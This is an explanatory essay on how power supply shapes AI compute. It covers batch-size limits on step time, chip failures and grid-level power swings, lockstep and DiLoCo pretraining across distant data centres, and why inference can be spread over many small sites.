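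Larger runs can use larger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than the amount of data. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size rises with about the square root of the number of training tokens. A run with 100 times as much data can therefore use batches ten times as large, but it needs ten times as many steps. If the run still has to finish in 100 days, each step has to take a tenth as long.

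Epoch AI extrapolated this rule to a run on 2,000 trillion tokens and got a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens and 1.8 million steps. Over 100 days, that allows 4.8 seconds per step, the source of the five-second figure. By the same rule, a run on 20 trillion tokens could take 48 seconds per step.

The five-second estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a few. The models behind the rule had at most a few billion weights, and other fits give different answers. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula to 246 training runs to find the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. For 2,000 trillion tokens, his formula gives a batch of about 300 million tokens, or 1.3 seconds per step. A rule from the developer DeepSeek, which Schaipp lists for comparison, gives about 2.9 billion tokens, or nearly 13 seconds. These rules describe the best batch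 size, not the critical one, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figure. But in all of them the batch grows more slowly than the data, so training on more data in the same time requires shorter steps.

Better methods can relax the limit somewhat. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the critical batch size changes during training, so the researchers started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. Their model with a billion weights reached slightly better quality than the original run in 43% fewer steps. If that held for a frontier model, each step could take about 1.75 times as long without lengthening the run. Bergsma and colleagues point out that a developer can also train a smaller model on more tokens, which raises the critical batch size and lets more chips work in parallel, although this usually takes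 more computing in total.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

Because every chip waits for all the others, one broken chip can stop the whole run. If each chip causes one interruption a year, a run on 150,000 chips is interrupted every three and a half minutes, and a run on 2.4 million chips is interrupted every 13 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) simulates this, assuming one interruption per chip per year and reconfiguration times of tens of seconds. In an elastic run, the system drops the group of chips that contains the broken one and continues with the rest after stopping briefly to reorganise. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by the elastic run's useful share.

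| Chips | Useful work without elasticity | Useful work in an elastic run | Chips' worth of useful work in an elastic run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 132,000 |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 240,000 |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 414,000 |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 696,000 |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 960,000 |

Doubling the run from 150,000 to 300,000 chips raises useful work by 82%, but doubling it from 1.2 million to 2.4 million raises it by only 38%. A 1 GW site can run about 370,000 GPUs, so at this failure rate it would lose roughly a quarter of its capacity. More power at one site would therefore add less useful work than the earlier calculations suggest, because they assume that output grows in proportion to power.

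The Google team calls the failure rate aggressive, and a high rate makes its alternative, DiLoCo, look better. DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that train separately and synchronize only occasionally. With 16 groups, the simulated run did useful work 86% of the time even at 2.4 million chips. In practice, an ordinary run will lose less time than in the simulation if chips fail less often or the system recovers faster, but the losses will still grow with the number of chips.

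A slow chip causes a milder version of the same problem. In Meta's data center, software sometimes has to reduce the GPUs' power to protect the electrical equipment. Meta projects that cutting a GPU from 1,200 to 1,000 watts lowers its pretraining performance by 5%, and cutting it to 900 watts lowers it by 12%. Suppose the software has to save 200 kilowatts in a job with 1,000 GPUs. Taking 200 watts from every GPU slows the job by 5%. Taking 300 watts from only 667 of them saves the same amount but slows the whole job by 12%, because the other 333 have to wait for the slower ones.

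Meta therefore spreads the cuts evenly across a job where it can. Even so, the part of the building with the least spare power limits how far Meta can turn up the GPUs in a large training job. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that uneven loads leave 5–10% of the site's power unused. In inference, a server with spare power could run faster without waiting for the others.

### Power that rises and falls with every step

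GPUs run close to full power during the computing part of a step, but their power draw falls sharply when they stop to exchange gradients. The older Nvidia H100's draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Since all the GPUs pause together, the drops add up.

At a 1 GW site, 370,000 GB200 GPUs drawing up to 1,200 watts each would use about 440 MW at full power. If they all cut their power draw by 80% at once, the site's draw would fall by about 350 MW and then jump back. The real swing would be smaller if the software overlapped computing and communication, and larger if other equipment in the racks idled too.

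Generators can't follow changes this fast. NVIDIA says they can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The rhythm of the changes is also a problem, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small pushes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in a real training job's power lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. According to their paper, long transmission lines resonate below about 1 cycle per second, neighbouring generators between about 1 and 2.5, and the shafts of large turbines at about 7 or above. Prolonged resonance can damage a turbine shaft.

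In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 cycles per second. It reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). It caused no serious disruption, but the power draw of a training run with 4.8-second steps would rise and fall at nearly the same frequency, 0.21 cycles per second, and a gigawatt site could produce a larger swing.

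Utilities respond with limits on how fast a customer's power can change, how much it can vary over short periods and how strongly it can oscillate at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet them:

- **Extra work for the GPUs.** Software runs pointless calculations during the pauses to keep the power up. Their version slowed training by less than 5% but used many processor cores to monitor the GPUs. Meta's simpler version runs all the time and backs off when it gets in the way. It removed the swings caused by training, at a cost of less than 3% of performance.
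- **A minimum power level.** The GB200 has a setting that stops its power from falling too far or too fast. With the minimum at 90% of rated power, a simulated job used 10.5% more energy. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so the power varies by at least 20%. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, this setting would not be enough.
- **Batteries or capacitors in the racks.** These store energy during the pauses and release it during the computing. They waste little energy but cost more and take up space. EasyRider is a design of this general kind that spreads a millisecond drop over 30 seconds or more.

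Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage with control of the GPUs, because storage large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive and rarely used. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply with a built-in filter.

These remedies reduce performance by a few percent or require some extra energy and equipment, so the power swings don't strictly limit the size of a site. The extra energy raises the electricity bill but not the peak, and storage could even lower the peak, letting a company run more GPUs on the same grid connection. But EasyRider reports that some data center projects have recently failed to get permission because of this instability, so the swings may also make a large training campus wait longer for power than its size alone would suggest.

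Inference doesn't have this rhythm, because users' requests arrive at different times and the GPUs that answer them don't pause together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) leaves inference out of its grid model on the grounds that it is intermittent and small in scale, though the second reason is becoming outdated as inference grows. Epoch AI notes that inference and research workloads fluctuate far more than training, which is fairly predictable. This is compatible with inference lacking a shared rhythm if Epoch AI means changes over hours, which a grid can follow more easily than changes every few seconds.

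### What has to be close together

Tensor and expert parallelism can't be spread over many distant sites, because they exchange data at every layer and the delays add up. The GPUs that share one copy of a model therefore have to be in the same rack or in racks near each other. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 may need only a single rack, drawing about 196 kW. Epoch AI's hypothetical model for a 10 GW run has 72 trillion weights, about 107 times as many. If the number of racks grows in proportion, one copy would need about 107 racks, drawing 21 MW.

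Ordinary pretraining must combine gradients every few seconds, but the copies of the model don't all have to be on one campus. Epoch AI calculates that a purpose-built fibre network could carry the gradients between sites thousands of kilometres apart in about a quarter of a second. Choukse and colleagues note that methods with looser synchronization avoid the waiting but have shown some loss of accuracy, so a company that uses them may end up with a worse model.

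A single campus also has practical advantages. It needs no long-distance fibre or permits in several states, has fewer links that can fail, and allows simpler software for scheduling and checkpoints. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus for these reasons whenever they can get the power. This preference makes the power limit at a single site matter today, but a company that can't get a gigawatt in one place could accept the inconvenience of using several sites.

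The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that the whole run has to be in one place. Each site does need room for at least one copy of the model and fast enough links to the other sites. A 300 MW site would have room for about 14 copies of Epoch AI's hypothetical model. A 25 MW site could hold only one, and a slightly larger model would not fit.

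## Pretraining one model across several sites

A company can synchronize distant sites at every step of pretraining if it buys enough fibre. It can also have the sites exchange updates much less often, though this may reduce the model's quality. Companies are already building fast networks between sites, mostly over short distances. Researchers have tested infrequent exchanges over much longer distances, but only with much smaller models.

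### Lockstep over dedicated fibre

Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run puts complete copies of the model at each of 23 sites and connects the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Each site processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. The sites then add up their gradients around the ring and all make the same update. The arithmetic is the same as on a single campus, so the distance between sites adds time but doesn't change the quality of the model.

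The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At the critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, each step of the 100-day run has to finish in 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI sets a target of 5% of that time for synchronization, or about a quarter of a second.

The exchange takes as long as the signal's journey plus the time to push all the data through the link:

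time = distance × delay per kilometre + gradient size ÷ link speed

A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so it goes around the ring in 24 milliseconds. The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond. At 16 bits per weight, the gradients total 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and a link of 6 petabits per second carries them in about 190 milliseconds. The whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the 100-day run would take at most five days longer. In practice, they could send the gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for the earlier ones.

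Six petabits per second is thirty times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic, but about 120 pairs of fibres can carry it at a small fraction of the cost of a 10 GW project. Epoch AI estimates that burying a cable costs $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself $6,700, which comes to $290 million for the ring. Switches add $120 million. The total, $410 million, is less than 1% of the $90 billion that the buildings would cost, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

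That total is probably too low because it covers only the trench, the fibre and the switches. Epoch AI left out amplifiers, which it estimates would add less than $5 million. Its list of costs also omits the transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of every channel. The ring would need about 345,000 of them, which at an assumed $10,000 each would cost $3.5 billion, about eight times as much as everything else in the network. Even with them included, the network would cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and racks.

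The length of a step matters more than the price of fibre. Schaipp's formula for the best batch size implied steps of 1.3 seconds for the same amount of data. A 220-millisecond exchange would take 17% as long as such a step, and getting back to 5% would take links of about 28 petabits per second. Two such links would need 56 petabits per second, but the smallest site in the plan, with 300 MW and about 1,530 racks, has network ports that can send only 44 in total. Port capacity would therefore limit the links before the cost of fibre did, and the exchange would have to overlap with the computing.

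The plan doesn't cover very small sites, and Epoch AI notes that a run over a thousand or more sites would need different methods. But the plan's assumptions can be scaled down to the imaginary company Forty, with its forty 25 MW sites. A 1 GW run would then train a model of about 23 trillion weights, with steps of about 8.5 seconds. One copy of the model would need around 7 MW, so each site would have room for three copies. If each site used half of its network ports for the links to its two neighbours, each link would carry 0.9 petabits per second, and the exchange would take about 0.43 seconds, or 5% of a step.

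If Forty's ring were also 4,800 km long, it would cost about $290 million, or perhaps $1.2 billion with transceivers. The larger figure is 5% of the $24 billion that the racks and buildings cost. That is a larger share than in the 10 GW plan because the trench costs the same however little traffic it carries. In principle, Forty could therefore put nearly all of its 1 GW into one pretraining run. Nobody has demonstrated this, and operators would have to keep forty links working.

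### Networks that companies have built

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that will have 1 GW of capacity when complete, spread over several data center buildings in one larger region. Meta joins the buildings' separate networks with a layer it calls backend aggregation. The trade publication Techstrong.it puts the capacity of that layer at 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions it connects, roughly three to eight times the capacity of the links in Epoch AI's plan. Meta's distances are much shorter, and a signal's round trip over 100 km takes about a millisecond.

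Google trained Gemini 2.5 in lockstep across several neighbouring buildings. Epoch AI guesses that the run used two to four buildings and about 40 MW, with a range of 20 to 200 MW. If that is right, Google is unlikely to have split the run for lack of power at one site, and the buildings may all have been on one campus. More recent runs seem to be spread over longer distances. Mehboob and Zink (2026) write in *PowerScale* that Google distributes the training of its largest models across several campuses and metropolitan areas.

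Microsoft has said that it wants to train single models across "multiple, geographically diverse" regions of its Azure cloud. One site is Fairwater in Wisconsin, where it plans several gigawatts of capacity. Mehboob and Zink say that Microsoft has linked data centers in different states with a dedicated network so that they work as one cluster, and that the design divides the model itself among the sites by pipeline or tensor parallelism. Pipeline parallelism is conceivable over such distances, but tensor parallelism would add seconds to each step.

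In the longest-distance lockstep test that Epoch AI describes, NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart. This is good evidence that lockstep works between two sites at that distance. A run across 23 sites would mainly test how often a link or site fails and how long the others have to wait.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, needs far less fibre because the sites synchronize only every H steps. Each site, or learner, starts with the same weights and trains on its own data with a standard optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. After H steps the learners compare how far they have moved:

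Δ = average over all learners of (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old stands for the weights every learner started from and θ_m for the weights learner m has reached. DiLoCo treats the average movement Δ as a gradient and passes it to an outer optimizer, OuterOpt. If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of the learners' weights. In the DiLoCo experiments, the model came out much better when the outer optimizer also used momentum, which carries part of the previous movement forward.

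*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings for the outer step, which takes 0.7 of the average movement and then adds 0.9 of the change since the last round. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 1.10 and 1.06. The average movement is 0.08, and 0.7 of it brings the weight to 1.056. In the first round, momentum adds another 0.9 × 0.056, bringing the weight to 1.106. The outer step has moved the weight further than either learner did, on the assumption that the next round will move it in the same direction.

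Synchronizing every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, but the remaining traffic comes all at once, so the learners still need a fast link or have to wait. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and sending a different fragment at each step. The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. But all the learners have to keep pace, so one slow site delays the rest.

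*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this last constraint. A program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the reference copy of the weights. Each learner sends it fragments and, without pausing, overwrites its own fragments with the versions it gets back. Google's main experiments used 24 fragments, each synchronized once every 24 steps, so each learner sent one fragment per step. The syncer can update a fragment once one learner has reported, but it waits up to one step for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.

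Google tested the grace period by training a small model on eight learners that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead after a single report, the chips were always busy, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Adding the grace period raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and still kept the chips always busy.

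Adding learners also shrinks their average movement. The Google team found that different learners move in nearly perpendicular directions, so the average of 16 movements is only about a quarter as long as any one of them. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the results. For a model of 2 billion weights on 16 learners, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

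### How much fibre DiLoCo saves

In a simulation with eight data centers, a model of 5 billion weights and steps of one second, lockstep training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 when the learners' updates were rounded from 16 bits per number to 4. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares 198 with 0.84, a factor of 236. Rounding accounts for a factor of four in that comparison, and the lockstep figure has no rounding. When neither method uses rounding, the reduction in bandwidth is a factor of 60.

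Rounding to 4 bits raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) by 0.09% in a test on a model with 2 billion weights. The text score barely changed, but the average image score fell from 36.6 to 34.4. Rounding to 2 bits raised the loss by 32%, so 4 bits is close to the limit for simple rounding.

With DiLoCo, the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan could exchange their whole model once every 24 steps. They would have about 115 seconds to move 1.15 petabits, which takes 10 terabits per second, about a fifth of what one pair of fibres can carry. One pair would therefore replace 120. This would save little money on a new route, because most of the cost of the fibre is in the trench. The benefit would go to a company that could rent capacity on existing cables and so avoid both the digging and the permits.

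### Whether the models are as good

The Google team compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary lockstep training at three model sizes, using eight learners. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text, lockstep | Text, DiLoCo | Images, lockstep | Images, DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
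| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

DiLoCo did about as well as lockstep training on text and slightly worse on images at every model size. When the smallest model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, fifty times as many, DiLoCo was ahead on both, by 64.9 to 64.5 on text and 52.1 to 50.6 on images. The Google team concludes that the method gets better relative to lockstep training as runs grow. The results fit that, though differences of a point or less are probably within the noise.

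The main weakness of this evidence is the small scale of the training runs. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has about 220 times as many weights as the largest model in the table and trained on about 210 times as many tokens. The number of sites matters too. In tests with the smallest model, 16 learners did slightly worse than smaller groups, mainly on images, where the average score fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to make up for this, and a run across Epoch AI's 23 sites would depend on their being right.

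Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model on learners that really were far apart, with one in the US Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Douillard reports that the regions shared links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper puts the advantage at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The team hadn't reserved extra bandwidth, which a company planning a large lockstep run certainly would do.

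In the paper's other, more useful comparison for the same run, the eight scattered learners trained about as fast as eight learners in one data center. One fragment of this model is about 8 gigabits, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at the speeds Douillard gives, and the paper reports that each synchronization reliably fitted within one computing step. The run is therefore good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo can keep a slow link from slowing training. The paper gives no test scores for the finished model, so the evidence on quality only goes up to 9 billion weights.

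### Two runs with opposite results

Two experiments from outside Google seem to contradict each other. Lorica reports that the company Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion weights on GPU clusters in the US and Asia, 9,000 miles apart. A 25-gigabit link connected the sites, which exchanged updates less often than in ordinary training. The company says the model performed slightly better than its baseline.

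Bandwidth was a bigger obstacle than distance. A signal can cross 9,000 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a second, but sending one copy of the model's gradients over that link, at 16 bits per weight, would take about 20 seconds. Sites training in lockstep would have spent most of their time waiting for gradients.

Palanciyan and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. They used a DiLoCo-style method with 100 steps between exchanges. After 20,000 steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained entirely on Snellius with the same number of steps and tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 28 means that predicting the next token is about as uncertain as choosing among 28 equally likely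 ones.

An earlier run on LUMI and Snellius did worse still, at 37.5, and took 19 hours and 48 minutes, about three and a half times as long as the 5 hours and 41 minutes Snellius needed alone. In a separate timing test with 100 steps between exchanges, sending the weights and saving checkpoints took up 32% of the time. Snellius was also much faster than LUMI and could sit idle for 75% of a round unless the researchers gave it more work. Exchanging every 1,000 steps would cut the overhead to 5.7%, but the copies of the model would drift further apart between exchanges.

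These two results can't settle whether DiLoCo harms a model. Core Automation's model was about fifty times larger, and Google's experiments suggest that size helps. Core Automation's sites also had a fast private link, while the supercomputers took 90 to 99 seconds to exchange a 1.3-gigabyte file. In the three-site run, LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway, and Snellius finished alone.

The baselines differ as well. Palanciyan and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps, number of tokens and combined batch size. They point out that an earlier study found distributed training better than centralized training after letting the distributed version take about eight times as many steps, each on a smaller batch. Choices like this can affect whether a distributed run beats its baseline, and so can the tuning of the baseline. A higher learning rate (the size of each change to the weights)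 improved the centralized model's perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, more than half the size of the gap to the three-site run. Lorica also warns against comparing the two experiments directly.

The evidence so far suggests that small models lose quality when trained across poorly matched sites, but it doesn't show the same loss in models with tens of billions of weights. A test at that size, with public results and a carefully matched baseline, would be more informative than either experiment.

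### Training over the public internet

Training a large model in lockstep across sites requires fast links, so a company that wants to use spare chips at other sites has to build or rent a network. Epoch AI calculates that a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could exchange the gradients of a 560-million-weight model in about a second. A single exchange for Epoch's 72-trillion-weight model would take 32 hours.

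Even with DiLoCo, home or office connections are still very slow for training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that chips training with ordinary DiLoCo computed only 36% of the time at 100 megabits per second and 53% at 200. Training during the exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, hardly changed these figures. That method can overlap communication with about five training steps before quality suffers, and a model of 1.5 billion weights takes about four minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. In a test that added the overlap to the paper's usual settings without dividing the model into fragments, training diverged after about 900 steps.

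Google's paper cites one larger project, Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion weights that its developers pretrained over the internet with participants who didn't have to trust one another. It is a thousand times smaller than the model in Epoch AI's plan. Epoch AI expects internet training to make some use of spare chips but not to produce a frontier model, and the gap in size supports this for at least the next few years. The limits of internet training hardly matter to companies with their own data centers, which can rent much faster links.

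### Following the power at each site

The power a site can spare for training varies, because other work uses some of the site's supply and a site that has accepted curtailment has to draw less when the grid is short. In a lockstep run, a site that turns down its chips slows every other site. Mehboob and Zink add that the waiting GPUs still draw 25–35% of their peak power, so the delay wastes energy as well as time.

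The PowerScale system groups sites into clusters by their distance from each other and their available power. The sites in a cluster synchronize often over short links. Each cluster then sends one combined update to a global aggregator without waiting for the other clusters, and does so less often towards the end of training, when the weights change little. In a simulation with 100 sites, PowerScale took the same time or slightly less than a system in which every site reported directly to the aggregator, and it used up to 3.9 times less energy.

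PowerScale's 3.9-fold energy saving largely reflects an inefficient baseline. If the energy for computing is fixed, as Mehboob and Zink argue, the baseline must have spent at least about three quarters of its energy on communicating and waiting. A 10 GW run on Epoch AI's network would lose at most 5% of its time to these, so it has much less to save. The design seems most useful for a company with many scattered sites and ordinary links between them.

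Google's experiments with spare capacity are closer to what a large company would need. Google trained a model with 2 billion weights on four learners that were always available and added others for part of the run, to imitate computing that becomes free at night. When the number of learners doubled during these periods, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the time it took without the extra learners, as fast as the added chips allowed, and test scores didn't suffer. Lockstep training took 2% longer with the same extra chips than with none, because every new site had to receive a full copy of the model before the run could continue and the links had no reserved capacity.

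A site that has to leave the grid for a few hours could drop out of the run and rejoin later with a fresh copy of the model from another learner. Palanciyan and colleagues had four departures in a run of almost 24 hours. They reassigned 1.2% of the data blocks and lost none. Curtailment is therefore much less of a problem for a run that tolerates missing sites. A company could accept interruptible power at some sites, and get connected sooner, without stopping the whole run each time the grid is short of power.

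### Why companies still prefer one campus

Even if 23 linked sites could pretrain one model, developers are still planning very large campuses. Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming can grow to 10 GW.

Reliability is one reason. A broken cable or a blackout is worse than a chip failure because it lasts longer and removes hundreds of megawatts at once. The number of extra failures may matter less. If each of the 23 sites and 23 links failed once a month, the run would have an extra interruption about every 16 hours. But with 3.7 million GPUs that each fail once a year, the rate Google assumed in its simulation, a chip would already fail every nine seconds. A lockstep run can continue with fewer sites if the software can regroup them quickly, and Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't need to stop at all.

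Getting permits may be harder than paying for the network. A fibre ring through a dozen states needs permission from many authorities, and each site has its own regulators and must find its own skilled workers and materials. Epoch AI's cost estimate leaves out the delay this could cause. The network would cost only $410 million, but if it were a year late, the company might have to use $150 billion of racks for lower-priority work during that year.

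Companies also don't know how they will want to train in a few years. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If a better method needed the copies of a model to exchange data at every layer, a company with one large campus could adopt it, while a company with 23 sites would have to keep using the old method for its largest models. Current trends favour scattered sites, so a large campus protects a company if those trends change. That protection is worth less to a company that can fill scattered sites with inference.

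Epoch AI predicts that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and turn to distributed clusters at scales above 10 GW, with several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts at each location. Meta is distributing its compute at a smaller scale. Its Prometheus cluster will have 1 GW and already depends on a network between separate buildings. Meta may have had reasons other than power, such as land or the use of existing buildings, but its engineers can't have expected a very large penalty for splitting a run over 100 km.

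Epoch AI concludes from this that power, while a major challenge, is "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling". The argument is strong where it concerns the site limit. A company that can train in lockstep across several sites doesn't need 10 GW at any one of them, and no known technical obstacle prevents this at distances of hundreds of kilometres. If DiLoCo keeps its quality at larger sizes, the links will also be easier to get.

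The argument is weaker on the supply of power itself. Every site in the plan has more than 300 MW of spare gas capacity nearby, which puts it above the 200 MW at which connection requests take over 55 months. Splitting the run lets a company wait in 23 queues at once and avoids the need for new long-distance power lines, but it doesn't shorten any of the queues. Getting below 200 MW per site would take more than 50 sites. A 10 GW run also uses 10 GW of the company's fleet limit wherever the chips are. Distributed training lets a company pretrain on power that would otherwise be too scattered, but the company still has to decide whether pretraining is the best use for it.

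## Why inference can be divided among sites

Inference can run on moderate amounts of power spread across many places, the kind of supply that makes pretraining difficult. A company that answers requests from forty small sites doesn't need a petabit fibre ring or a new training method, because the sites need to exchange almost no data.

### What happens to one request

The chips answer a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel and save intermediate results for each one in the key-value (KV) cache. In the second, called decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes a full pass through the model, which uses the weights and the whole cache, and then gets its own entry in the cache.

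Servers usually handle many requests together because reading the weights from memory is slow. A GPU that has loaded part of a layer applies it to dozens of users' tokens at once. These requests share the chips and the weights, but each has its own cache and none uses another's results.

Serving a request does not change the model's weights, so inference does not need the synchronization that pretraining does. Sites in Ohio and Norway that hold the same model can serve requests for weeks without exchanging anything, until the developer replaces the model.

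The chips that share one copy of the model still need fast links, because they use tensor and expert parallelism as in training. Inference is therefore easy to divide among sites only if each copy of the model stays at one site.

### The smallest useful site

A GB200 rack's 72 GPUs have about 13 terabytes of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, so one rack can hold it with about 12 terabytes left for users' caches. At about 196 kW per rack, a 25 MW site can power around 125 racks, each with its own copy of the model.

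Some models may be too large for one rack. Epoch AI's hypothetical model of 72 trillion weights would fill most of the memory in six racks. Twelve racks, drawing about 2.4 MW, would leave more than half of the memory free for caches. Training the same model might take 107 racks, because the chips also have to store gradients and the intermediate results for the backward pass. For inference, the developer could split the model among racks by pipeline parallelism, which would allow slower links between racks than inside them. A model larger than a rack raises the minimum size of a site, but the developer can still use many sites.

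Google links its own AI chips, called TPUs, in much larger groups. According to Gerber (2026), a pod of up to 9,216 TPUs draws about 10 MW. Even a model that needed a whole pod could run on a site with a hundredth of the power of a 1 GW campus.

The smallest site anyone wants to build is much bigger than one rack. Ben Sooter, who works on small data centers at EPRI, says in NVIDIA AI Podcast's *Powering the AI Inference Wave with EPRI's Ben Sooter* (2026) that EPRI asked whether 3 or 5 MW would be enough for the technology companies that might use the sites. The answers seem to be settling around 20 MW, a hundred times the power of one rack. This is probably because of fixed costs, since a site needs a grid connection, permits and staff whether it holds one rack or a hundred.

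### How much data a site sends and receives

If a 25 MW site has about 9,000 GPUs, each generating 1,000 tokens a second, and a token of text takes 4 bytes, the site sends out 36 megabytes a second, or about 0.3 gigabits per second. At 50 tokens per second for each user, it serves 180,000 people at once.

The assumed speed may be too low, but the hardware sets an upper limit. One GPU in a GB200 rack performs at most 5 × 10^15 operations per second. A model like DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, at about two operations each, so the GPU can read or write at most about 68,000 tokens per second. No real server reaches that speed, but even if every GPU did, the whole site would send and receive just under 20 gigabits of text per second.

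Agents, which use a model to work through a task in many steps, send it far more text than they get back. A coding agent may send the model 100 tokens of files and earlier conversation for every token it receives. Resending all of that with each call would bring the site's traffic to about 29 gigabits per second. The chips could not process that much text from scratch, so traffic could reach this level only if most of the text were already in the cache.

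| What the site handles | Assumption | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written text | 1,000 tokens per second per GPU | 0.3 gigabits per second |
| The same text, one message per token | 200 bytes per token, with labels | 14 gigabits per second |
| Text at the hardware's ceiling | 68,000 tokens per second per GPU | 19 gigabits per second |
| Agents that resend their history | 100 tokens read for each one written | 29 gigabits per second |
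| Images to read | 1,000 tokens per second per GPU, 1,000 bytes per token | 72 gigabits per second |

Even the image case would use less than 1% of one fibre pair's capacity. If the same 25 MW site joined 39 others in lockstep pretraining, each of its links would have to carry about 0.9 petabits per second, three million times the traffic for written text.

The site also needs a copy of the weights whenever the developer releases a new model. Sending a terabyte over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes. Small sites beside substations may not need new cables, because substations already have fibre-optic lines, as Marc Spieler of Nvidia points out in AI Nexus Daily's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026), a repost of an article from the engineering association IEEE.

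### How much distance matters

At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel through fibre to a site 1,000 km away and back. The round trip to a site 6,000 km away, roughly the width of the Atlantic, takes 60 milliseconds. Actual delays are somewhat longer because cables don't run in straight lines.

This delay occurs only once per request. The site sends each token as soon as the model writes it, so an answer from a distant site starts later but then arrives at the same pace as one from a nearby site. If a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens at 50 per second, the answer takes 40 seconds, and crossing the Atlantic adds about 0.15% to that time.

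Placing an inference site far from its users adds little to their wait. Construction Dive reports that Pete Sacco, who runs a data center construction company, told an industry conference that a distant site can take about 10 milliseconds to answer a query, which he considers far too long for inference. But a model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so moving the site next door would save the user about half the time it takes to write one token.

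Ten milliseconds could matter when a model controls a machine, since a car at motorway speed travels about 30 centimetres in that time. An attorney for the developer of a proposed 5 MW site in Virginia lists robotic surgery, public safety drones and driver assistance among the site's possible uses, according to WVTF's *Storage company looks to make small data center* (2026). If such uses become common, they will need sites near their users, which is a reason to divide inference further.

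### Sending requests where there is room

A company with many sites needs software to decide which site should handle each request. Google Cloud's multi-cluster gateway, for example, puts a single entry point in front of groups of servers in different regions. *Introducing multi-cluster GKE Inference Gateway* (Rye and Guedez, 2026) announced it as a preview.

The company runs copies of its model in each region and writes the routing rules in one central place. The servers report how busy they are, for example how full their KV caches are. Every request in progress takes up cache memory, so a site with a nearly full cache has little room for more. The gateway sends each new request to a site with room, and if a region fails, it sends that region's requests elsewhere.

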